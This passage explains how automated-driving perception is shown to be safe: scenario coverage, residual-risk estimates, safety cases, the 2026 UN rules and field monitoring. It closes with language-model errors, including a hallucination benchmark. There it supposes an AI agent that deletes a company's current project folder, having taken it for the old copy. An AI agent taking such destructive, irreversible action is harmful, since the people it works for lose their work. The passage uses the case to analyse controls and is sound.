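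ISO expects the distance driven between unintended behaviours to increase as developers remove faults, and to drop whenever they add a function. In 2019 it allowed manufacturers to reduce endurance runs by using results from earlier projects, provided they justified the reuse. Betschinske and colleagues are more cautious about such reuse, because even a small software change can considerably alter the car's behaviour.

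How much survives an update depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the manufacturer can still use | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| New planner | Sensor recordings and the detector's error rates | How often the new planner gets into situations where those errors are dangerous |
| New detector software | Sensor recordings, through replay | That the replay gives the same results as the real car |
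| New or moved sensor | Very little | That old recordings match what the new sensor would record |
| Larger operational design domain | Driving in the old domain, if the software is the same | Safety on the added roads or in the added weather |

Recordings also become weaker evidence as they are reused. If a replay reveals a false braking and developers adjust the detector until it disappears, a second run without the error on the same recordings is weak evidence, since the software may have improved only on those scenes. A manufacturer can keep some recordings away from its developers, but they become a little less independent each time it uses them to choose between versions. Recordings also become outdated as traffic changes. However many kilometres it covers, a recording from before electric scooters became common can't show how a detector handles them.

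## Which situations the tests must cover

Even 30 million hours of driving prove little if the car never encounters the situations it handles badly. ISO 21448 therefore also covers scenarios, which are sequences of scenes and the events that link them. One example is a lorry stopping in the car's lane while the sun is low.

### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously.

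| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car brakes for a lorry that has stopped in daylight | Area 2: the car misses the same lorry below a low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: a tractor is towing a boat, which nobody thought of, but the car copes | Area 3: a lorry lies on its side, and the detector doesn't recognise its underside |

The lorry below the low sun can be in Area 2 for a car with only a camera and in Area 1 for a car that also has radar. Whether a situation counts as known also depends on the manufacturer or test organisation, because each may have its own database, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023).

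Manufacturers have to shrink both hazardous areas. If a test drive reveals the problem with overturned lorries, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2. If engineers then retrain the detector and the car brakes in time, the scenario moves to Area 1. A growing list of known hazards can therefore be a sign of progress, as long as the engineers also fix them.

Clause 10 of the standard covers known scenarios. Manufacturers verify the sensing, the planning algorithm and the actuators, then the integrated system, and evaluate the residual risk from scenarios they know to be hazardous. Under Clause 11, they evaluate the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, which is the main purpose of long road tests. The "likelihood of encountering an unknown scenario leading to hazardous behaviour" must be sufficiently small. ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, but Birkemeyer and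 colleagues note that it gives no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur.

### Three meanings of coverage

Engineers say that tests "cover" the operational design domain (ODD), the parameters of a scenario or the triggering conditions of a sensor. Full coverage of one of these is little evidence that the tests cover the others.

Coverage of the ODD means that the tests include its roads, weather and traffic. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measure it with categories, such as "cut-in", and tags, such as "truck":

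coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N is the number of recorded scenarios with a given tag in a given category, and n is the number the engineers want for that combination. Because of the minimum, thousands of examples of a common combination can't make up for a missing rare one.

The formula gave 100% coverage for n = 10 when applied to more than 200,000 scenarios from the highD motorway recordings, with ten categories and 18 tags. Even the rarest of the 180 combinations of category and tag occurred 12 times. But the tags describe only the type, position and movement of other vehicles, so this result does not measure coverage of rain or darkness.

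De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the moments in the recorded driving belonged to at least one of their categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100%, and so would replacing the whole list with "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere". A coverage percentage is therefore only as informative as the list of categories behind it. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes how to find combinations of features that could occur in the ODD but are missing from the recordings, so that engineers know what to test next.

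Coverage of the parameter space concerns the variations within one scenario. Birkemeyer and colleagues give the example of a car driving through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Each pair of speeds is a separate concrete test. A test suite could include a pedestrian crossing in every kind of street but use only one walking speed.

The triggering conditions depend on the sensor and the error under study. For phantom objects detected by radar on a motorway, Adee and colleagues suggest examining steel bridges and tin cans. For lidar position errors in a city, they suggest weather, exhaust gases and reflections. Tests that cover every road type and speed in the ODD could still miss a triggering condition such as a steel bridge.

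Distance matters too, because fog affects the detection of distant objects more than that of near ones. Adee and colleagues therefore divided the area around their test car into cells of 20 by 10 m and estimated the miss rate in each. A single test in fog with a vehicle 20 m ahead would leave most of those cells untested.

Developers can also search their data for triggering conditions that nobody has listed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) starts from a statistical model of the known conditions. If a type of scene contradicts the model more often than expected by chance, the method attributes the excess to a new condition. At a significance level of 5%, about five contradictions in 100 checks would be normal, but 20 would suggest an unlisted condition.

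### Ten factors, 9.8 million cases

Suppose a scenario has ten factors, such as speed, distance, rain and the height of the sun, and engineers choose five values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If each simulation takes a minute, 1,000 computers need about a week to run them all. With 20 factors, they would need about 180,000 years.

Pairwise selection includes every pair of values at least once. For ten factors with five values each, this takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough. But a suite that combines low sun with a wet road, low sun with a white lorry, and a wet road with a white lorry may never combine all three. Any three factors have 125 combinations, and a suite of 40 tests can include at most 40 of them.

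Engineers can instead draw values at random according to how often they occur in traffic. The results reflect ordinary driving but mostly miss rare combinations. In 10,000 draws, a combination that occurs once in 100,000 cases has about a 10% chance of appearing.

In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021) sample more often from the tails of the parameter distributions, where the critical situations are. This works well for very short gaps between cars, but it helps with low sun only if the height of the sun is one of the parameters.

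Optimisation methods search for the worst case directly, for example by changing the other vehicles' paths until the car has as little room as possible. Birkemeyer and colleagues warn that such a search can stop at a case that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. The search also doesn't explore the rest of the scenario space. They recommend combining optimisation with systematic selection and recorded traffic.

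### Where scenarios come from

Manufacturers have four main sources of scenarios, each with its own gaps.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert analysis | Conditions that follow from how a sensor works, such as glare | Anything the experts don't think of |
| Crash data | Situations in which people were hurt | Mistakes that human drivers hardly ever make, such as braking for a phantom |
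| Recorded traffic | Ordinary situations and their frequency | Rare situations, and sensor problems if the recordings come from a drone |
| Exploratory driving | Surprises that affect the car's own sensors | Places and seasons outside the test programme |

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and found that methods based on recorded data were the most common. The movements of other road users received the most attention, and temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites, received the least. Construction zones later led to two recalls of Waymo's cars. None of the automated methods covered everything that a real ODD would probably contain. The missing items included gravel, yellow lane markings, motorbikes, snow and a broken bulb in a traffic light.

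After a condition has been found, its frequency still has to be established. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* lists crash statistics, labelled driving data, weather records and road maintenance reports as possible sources, but notes that all of them would need a new kind of analysis. For example, a weather service records the hours of fog but not how often a lorry has broken down in it. Multiplying the frequency of fog by the frequency of breakdowns could give a badly wrong estimate, because fog itself may cause vehicles to stop.

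### Estimating what remains unseen

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the types of situation that testers have met exactly once:

probability that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all encounters

This is because when we remove one encounter at random from the records, its type is missing from the remaining records if and only if that type had occurred exactly once.

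Suppose test cars have encountered 2,000 unusual objects, and 60 types of object, such as a bathtub or a loose horse, have each appeared only once. The chance that the next unusual object is of a new type is about 60/2,000, or 3%. If the cars encounter one unusual object per 100 km, they will encounter a new type about every 3,300 km.

Engineers can apply the same estimate to Area 3 by counting only the types that the car handled badly. If there are three of these among the 60, the chance is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which means one new hazardous type per 67,000 km. An estimate based on three types is very rough, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

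The method assumes that the world doesn't change and that encounters are independent. If delivery robots appear on the streets next year, this year's records can't be used to predict how often cars will meet them. Encounters also come in clusters. If a car passes the same fallen tree every day for a week, it records the tree seven times. The tree then no longer counts as a type seen once, so the estimate is too low.

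*Forking* (2026) used the method to predict how often new text would continue a word sequence in a way not found in the training text. The estimates were 6% to 14% too low, partly because natural text violates the independence assumption. The error for traffic data could be larger or smaller.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide situations into types. If they count all loose animals as one type, fewer types appear only once and the estimate falls, although the roads are the same. A single sighting may also be too little to test a detector, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to count situations observed fewer times than a chosen minimum, as well as those nobody has seen.

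The estimate also doesn't remove the need for a lot of driving. With 2,000 encounters, the smallest measurable rate above zero is one in 2,000, which is far too coarse to show that a system meets a limit of one death per 10 million hours.

### One noise limit for every scenario

Manufacturers must also decide how bad conditions may get in each scenario. In June 2026, Priyadershi and Frtunikj, two engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA, showed in *When and How Severely* that a single limit for all scenarios can be misleading. They tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a written explanation, such as that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking.

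The model was run on 1,996 recorded clips, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances: four strengths of random pixel noise (10, 30, 50 and 70), two levels of fog, darkening and brightening. The noise limit, defined as the highest strength at which the average path error stayed within 15% of the error on clean images, was 50 for all scenarios together.

Severity was measured on the runs in which a disturbance changed the explanation. In these runs, the path moved about five times as far from the original as in the other runs. The path changes were sorted into six bands, and the top two were treated as severe. The table shows the six scenarios with at least 30 clips.

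| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit | Severe share of runs with a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 11.8% |

The overall limit was too conservative for four of the six scenarios. The evidence is fairly strong for turning right and passing. It is only suggestive for stop signals and intersections, where the limit stayed at 70 in 56% and 58% of the resampled datasets, respectively. The model also only narrowly failed the overall test at strength 70. Its average error on the clips with a scenario label was 2.214 m, and it would have passed at 2.209 m.

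The severity results matter more for safety. Traffic lights and stop signs remain visible in heavy noise, but if the noise does change the model's decision, the vehicle may drive on instead of stopping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose that, in each scenario, the noise must stay within that scenario's limit and the severe share must stay within a severity budget.

They leave open how to derive this budget from a level of risk that society accepts. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one severe crash at stop signals per 100 million hours, and the car meets heavy noise at a stop signal once per 1,000 hours. If the explanation then changes in a quarter of cases, and one severe path change in ten leads to a severe crash, the budget is:

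10⁻⁸ / (10⁻³ × 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.0004, or 0.04%

The measured share of 11.8% is about 300 times as high. The quarter is roughly the rate in the study, but all the other inputs are invented for this example, and a manufacturer would have to measure them. The study has no data on collisions or on how often such noise occurs in traffic.

It also covers only one model and one dataset, and includes no tests of delayed or missing images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the 15% limit reasonable but arbitrary. A seventh scenario, steering slightly right around an obstacle, had a noise limit of only 30, but this result comes from just seven clips.

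### Gaps in the data

A machine-learning detector also needs training and test data that cover the situations it will meet. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the whole life of a dataset, from collecting and labelling the images to maintaining them, and analyses the hazards that gaps in the data can cause.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector. The developers first define its input space, which includes the conditions in the ODD and technical properties such as image resolution. One requirement is that the detector find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 m.

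An average like this can hide failures in a particular condition. If snow covers the sign in 2% of the test frames, a detector that misses the sign in all of them but finds it in 97% of the others still scores 95% overall. If the test set contains no snow, the problem doesn't affect the score.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must identify and report any requirement that the AI system meets for only part of its input space. The engineers responsible for the whole car can then add a map of stop signs, for example, or prevent the system from operating in snow. This works only if the developers have divided the data finely enough to notice that snow is a problem.

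### When a simulation counts as evidence

Simulations can fill gaps in the recordings, but Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests of perception essential because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The draft also applied this requirement to track and road tests (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). A proposal submitted two weeks before the vote, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

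A manufacturer can check a simulation by repeating some of its scenarios on a test track. Suppose the real detector first finds a pedestrian dummy at 50 m and the simulated detector finds it at 65 m. At 50 km/h, the simulated car has about one more second to brake, so it could avoid collisions that the real car would not. The simulation may still be good enough for testing how the planner responds to a given list of objects. A close match in daylight would be poor evidence that the simulation is accurate in fog.

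### No list proves that it is complete

A manufacturer can't prove that its list of scenarios is complete, however many it collects. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises a more practical problem. If there are very many rare triggering events, finding enough of them before release may cost too much, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

Suppose 10,000 kinds of hazardous situation each occur once per 100 million km, so that one of them occurs every 10,000 km on average. A test fleet that drives a million km encounters about 100 such situations, nearly all of different kinds. Even if the engineers fix how the system handles every one they find, about 99% of the risk from these situations remains.

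The usual reply is that manufacturers must keep looking for hazards after release, which Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers. In the same example, a fleet that drives a billion kilometres a year would meet each kind of hazardous situation about ten times in a year and find almost all of the kinds in that time. Even if the engineers fixed each kind immediately after it first appeared, the fleet would still go through about 10,000 of these situations on public roads.

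Ploeg and colleagues' approval procedure, designed for Singapore, would let authorities restrict the cars to certain areas or conditions at first. The cars would upload their data almost in real time, and new situations would be added to the scenario database. The restrictions limit the harm while the database is growing, but the data must also show what the car failed to notice, such as a pedestrian who jumped out of the way.

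## How a safety case argues that perception is safe enough

Nobody can prove that a list of test scenarios is complete, so a manufacturer has to argue in a safety case that its evidence is sufficient. The main claim might be that the car causes at most one severe crash per 100,000 hours. The evidence includes test results, analyses and driving records. The argument connects this evidence to the main claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test.

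The claim that a car stops for stationary vehicles might depend on three smaller claims: the detector finds them, the planner brakes for them and the brakes work. All three could be true and the car could still crash, because the detector might find the vehicle too late. To prevent such gaps, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues follow a recommendation by the computer scientist John Rushby in *The missing link*: every step inside the argument should be deductive, so that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. Engineers generalise from a sample of tests only at the bottom of the argument, where evidence directly supports the claims.

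### From a wrong frame to a dangerous pattern

Salay and colleagues found that earlier safety cases didn't connect the car's behaviour with the detector's accuracy. One template they discuss includes a sample claim that the car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles. Another claim is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

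Their own template starts with a single frame, which consists of one input (such as a lidar scan) and the detector's output for it. The perception task defines the correct output for every input, and any other output is a misperception. Read literally, this definition includes a box that is a centimetre too long, so almost every frame from a busy street contains a misperception.

The next step is to identify the misperceptions that could affect safety. A frame pattern describes one kind of error in a single frame, such as a missed object within 20 m, and a misperception pattern describes how often that error occurs over a stretch of driving, such as in at least 30% of the frames. Looking at many frames together avoids a weakness of the decision-based definition by Oboril and colleagues, under which each frame with a missed object can look harmless by itself.

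A misperception pattern is hazardous only in certain scenarios, which engineers take from the hazard analysis of the whole car. For example, when the car is waiting to turn left and another car is approaching, the hazardous behaviour is turning too early. The hazardous misperception pattern combines this scenario with every sequence of errors that would cause that behaviour, such as several frames in which the detector misses the approaching car or places it too far away.

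Engineers can then add up the risk:

crash risk from perception ≤ Σ over patterns of (exposure × pattern rate × crash rate) + remainder

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The pattern rate is the probability that the detector produces the pattern in that scenario, and the crash rate is the probability that a crash follows. Engineers split the pattern rate by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or crowded streets.

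The remainder covers hazardous patterns that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a set of American pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave a remainder of 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers' crashes apply to automated cars, which is doubtful.

### A stopped vehicle ahead

In the worked example, a car using the lidar detector PointPillars drives through a small city in clear summer daylight at up to 40 km/h. A vehicle has stopped in the car's lane. The car should start braking gently, at 2 m/s², about 35 m from the vehicle and stop 4 m short of it. In an emergency, the car can brake at 2.9 m/s².

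If the detector loses the vehicle, the car may stop braking and even accelerate. In the worst case Salay and colleagues found, this happens 19.65 m from the vehicle, when the car has slowed to about 29 km/h. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration, the car is travelling at about 34 km/h with 15.5 m left, almost exactly the distance it needs for an emergency stop, so it cannot avoid a crash if the detector loses the vehicle for any longer.

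The detector processes ten frames per second, so an interruption of 0.48 seconds spans five frames. The tracking software keeps following a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The hazardous pattern is therefore at least 14 missed frames, consecutive or not, during an approach of up to 55 frames. The calculation cautiously treats every such sequence as a crash, although many are harmless, including two separate runs of nine misses.

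Salay and colleagues estimated how often the pattern occurs by running the detector on frames from the KITTI dataset that contained a car ahead. They classed a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 m. The upper limits in the table use 99% confidence intervals.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
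| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit for the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Together, these figures give at most one hazardous pattern in about 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped vehicle every 500 m, which means 80 approaches per hour at 40 km/h. The result is at most one crash per 125 hours, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The per-frame figure is so small because a frame lasts only a tenth of a second. Both figures are upper limits based on cautious assumptions, so they don't predict how often such a car would crash.

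Crowded scenes account for 89% of this limit, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. The researchers tested only 67 crowded frames, which leaves the miss rate there very uncertain. If they had tested as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and found the same miss rate, the limit would have fallen to about a ninth of its value. The easiest way to strengthen this safety case would therefore be to collect more crowded scenes before retraining the detector.

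### The requirement for the detector

The same calculation can derive the allowed miss rate from a tolerated crash rate. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one crash of this kind per 100,000 hours. At 80 approaches per hour, the hazardous pattern can occur in at most one in 8 million approaches. If misses in successive frames are independent, the detector can miss the vehicle ahead in at most about 4.6% of frames.

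Unlike average precision, this requirement applies only to the vehicle ahead. When developers retrain the detector, they can repeat the measurement on the same test frames and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. But if they change the tracking software or the braking, they also have to recalculate the 14 frames.

The requirement seems too easy to meet. In ordinary scenes, reducing the miss rate from 6.7% to 4.6% would make the hazardous pattern about 90 times as rare, assuming that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is so unusual that the detector keeps missing it, the hazardous pattern occurs in at least one in 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit.

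### What developers publish

Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published a framework for its safety case in 2021. According to *The missing link*, the framework is a tree of claims covering the whole development process, and the top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. One of its most detailed claims is that the systems engineering process is "appropriate for safety critical design". The framework includes no claims about individual components, so readers can't use it to find out how often Aurora's detector may miss a stopped vehicle.

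BMW's engineers described their method for sensors in more detail, but illustrated it with numbers chosen for clarity. In both cases, outsiders can examine the reasoning but cannot check whether the real system meets its limits.

### The UN rules of 2026

The safety case is now central to international regulation. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in the 1958 Agreement, most of which approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for countries in the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

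Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect in late January 2027. The global regulation has no direct legal effect. Each party decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin expects in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not turn it into binding rules.

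According to Sidley's analysis, the January draft of the global regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits. They must submit a safety case supported by simulations, track tests and road tests, and they must monitor their cars after release. The cars must record safety-related data. Authorities can examine the evidence and demand further tests.

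The draft requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task, but it sets no detection range or permitted miss rate. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

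The argument therefore depends heavily on how "relevant" is defined. Under Mori and colleagues' conditions, for example, vehicles count as relevant at much greater distances than under the RSS test. A manufacturer has to choose this boundary and defend it in its safety case, and an authority has to judge whether the choice is reasonable. Countries can also add detail. China's representative said its national rules would follow the draft but contain additional, more detailed provisions.

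Governments have also discussed whether a person can compensate for weak perception. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make the driving system always responsible for detecting and responding to priority vehicles, and would delete examples in which somebody intervenes remotely. A similar proposal concerned instructions from people directing traffic. Under such a rule, a manufacturer couldn't rely on a remote assistant, like the one who misjudged the school bus in Austin, to recognise an ambulance for the system.

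Governments discussed the guidance document in May and reviewed a revised version in September. GlobalAutoRegs lists a further version dated 13 November 2026. Adoption is possible in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance explains how to structure a safety case and when to report an event, but it can't add requirements to the regulations.

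### When driving contradicts the argument

A safety case written before release depends on estimates that may prove wrong once the vehicle drives on public roads. Safety performance indicators are measurements that help a manufacturer notice when an estimate is wrong. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as near misses.

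In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of such indicators on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an accuracy score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Like near-miss counts, both indicators are calculated from a list of vehicles, so they leave out any vehicle missing from that list.

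An indicator is more useful if it tests a particular claim. Suppose 100 cars like the one in the stopped-vehicle example each drive ten hours a day. Together they make 80,000 approaches a day, and the safety case allows about eight of these to have 14 or more missed frames. Software can count many of the missed frames afterwards. If a car first detects a stopped vehicle at 15 m, the software can go back through the earlier frames and check when the car should have detected it. If the fleet records 40 approaches a day with 14 or more missed frames, the claim is false, even if no car has crashed.

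The engineers then have to find out which part of the argument failed. The streets may be more crowded than they assumed. If crowded scenes made up 10% of driving instead of at most 4.3%, the calculated crash risk would more than double, even with the same detector. Or the cars may often meet a type of vehicle that the detector misses in every frame, which would invalidate the assumption of independence. Fixing the detector for that type of vehicle wouldn't be enough, because the same assumption may support claims about pedestrians and cyclists.

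The UN rules require manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical events and to report regularly on wider trends. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants reports to include the distance driven with the system on, because crash counts alone don't show how risky a system is. It also wants the reports to cover whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether a remote assistant was involved.

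The reporting rules still have gaps. The UK pointed out in October that the definition of a "critical occurrence" uses logically inconsistent language, so manufacturers could disagree about which events to report. The European Commission has proposed measurable criteria for classifying events, leading indicators, and an explicit link from findings on the road to corrective action and a review of the approval. An authority that learned of repeated late detections would then have to consider whether the approval was still justified.

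### Who looks for the mistakes

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the car, so its engineers may look for evidence that supports their claims and stop too early. One remedy is to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false. The template with the traffic-light example emphasises this approach.

In the stopped-vehicle example, such a search can find a flaw in the 14-frame limit, which assumes that the tracking software is already following the vehicle. If the detector hasn't found the vehicle by the time braking should begin, the software has no track to maintain. The car continues at 40 km/h and, after about 1.2 seconds, or 12 missed frames, can no longer stop in time. The claim that fewer than 14 misses can't cause a crash is therefore wrong.

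The statistics are also a problem, because a miss rate of 4.5% in 67 crowded frames means only three misses, too few for the approximation that Salay and colleagues used. An exact calculation raises the upper limit for the miss rate from 11% to about 15%. This makes the final upper limit for the crash rate about 16 times as high, or one crash per 8 hours. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the whole argument needs a more systematic treatment of confidence. Other claims, such as that analysts have found every relevant hazard, depend largely on judgement and have no confidence interval.

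Errors like these are a good reason to have an independent party check the argument. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The danger is greatest in the United States, where NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports suggests that the agency evaluate safety cases itself or require independent experts to do so. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, and the UN rules provide for audits and confirmatory tests.

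An independent assessor still depends on the manufacturer for most of the data, and suppliers can make access harder. In October 2026, the UK examined whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier would then need only one audit for several car models, but the UK listed withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible problems. An assessor who receives only a supplier's summary couldn't discover that a limit depends on three missed frames. Access to the raw results and the right to choose additional tests would help more than a second reading of the same document.

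Another option is a fixed test. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" in which automated cars would have to detect and respond to road users and objects as well as a human driver. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the draft's focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. A vision test is compatible with that focus because it can require a result without prescribing a sensor. It would fail a car that can't detect a pedestrian in plain view, but a car could pass it and still not recognise an overturned lorry. A vision test would therefore work best as a minimum requirement alongside the safety case.

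### Cars without an object list

In newer end-to-end driving systems, a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. The model doesn't necessarily produce a list of objects, so engineers may be unable to count the frames in which it missed a vehicle. They could instead define a hazardous pattern for the planned path, such as half a second in which the path leads into a stopped vehicle. This would still connect the model's output to a crash, but it wouldn't show whether the model failed to detect the vehicle or detected it and planned badly.

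Japan raised the issue in October 2026, citing the difficulty of reproducing an end-to-end system's behaviour and finding the causes of accidents. It proposed that governments first identify the problems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

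## Deciding which errors matter in general-purpose AI models

Even an end-to-end driving model performs only one task, whereas a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many that its developer never individually specified. A wrong number that is harmless in a quiz may be fatal in a conversation about a sick child.

The decision-based definition from driving needs only a small change to cover both situations. An error matters if it leads the person or program using the output to do something harmful or fail to do something necessary.

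### A child's dose and a deleted folder

Two invented cases show how far ISO 21448's chain from triggering condition to harm applies to general-purpose AI models. In one, a parent asks a chatbot how much fever syrup to give a child who weighs 12 kg. The right dose is 10 mg per kilogram, or 120 mg, but the chatbot answers 1,200 mg. In the other, a company tells an AI agent (a model that can run commands as well as write text) to delete an old copy of a project, and the agent deletes the current one.

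| Link | Child's dose | Deleted folder |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The model sometimes misplaces a decimal point when it converts units | The agent doesn't check a folder's contents before deleting it |
| Triggering condition | The parent gives the weight in grams | Two folders have almost the same name |
| Output insufficiency | 1,200 mg instead of 120 mg | The agent takes the current folder for the old copy |
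| Hazardous behaviour | The chatbot presents the dose as ready to use | The agent runs the delete command |
| Harm | The child is poisoned | The company loses a month's work |
| Who could still intervene | The parent, or a pharmacist if the parent asks one | A user who has to approve deletions, or an administrator with a backup |

The severity of the overdose depends on the drug, and ten times the right dose of some drugs can kill. The parent can prevent the harm only if something looks wrong. If the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, the correct dose is 5 ml and the wrong dose is 50 ml, which might well make a parent stop and read the label. If the medicine came as drops ten times as concentrated, the wrong dose would be an ordinary-looking 5 ml. The model makes the same error in both cases, but the second is much harder to control.

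A smaller error may not change the dose a parent gives. An answer of 125 mg works out at 5.2 ml of syrup, and most parents would still fill a 5 ml spoon. Too low a dose can also be dangerous. A tenth of the right dose would only leave a fever untreated, but with an epilepsy drug it could allow a seizure.

In the second case, the agent both misjudges the folder and acts on the mistake. A company can require a user to approve each deletion, but someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it, much as the driver of a level 2 car may stop watching the road.

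Because ISO 21448 counts only harm to people, analysts would normally rate the severity of a deletion of data as S0 and drop it from the analysis, which would be absurd for a tool whose main risk is losing data.

Deletion also differs from a car crash because people can sometimes undo it. With a backup from an hour earlier, the company loses an hour's work instead of a month's. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a paper on agents that help run computer networks, argues that reliability depends critically on the controls around the model, especially once the model can change things. These controls include independent checks before a command runs and a way to reverse it. An evaluation that scored only the agent's choice of folder would not test these controls.

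### Counting every wrong answer alike

Many evaluations of language models leave consequences out altogether. One example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is:

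hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table uses results for this version from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

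| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

The last column follows from the other two. Opus's 65% follows from its net score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

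None of these figures measures how many wrong answers could hurt somebody. The correct answer to one example question about the heating value of coal coke is 24.8. An answer of 28.0 counts as incorrect, just as 248 would. A model could halve its hallucination rate by guessing less about court cases and still give as many wrong doses as before.

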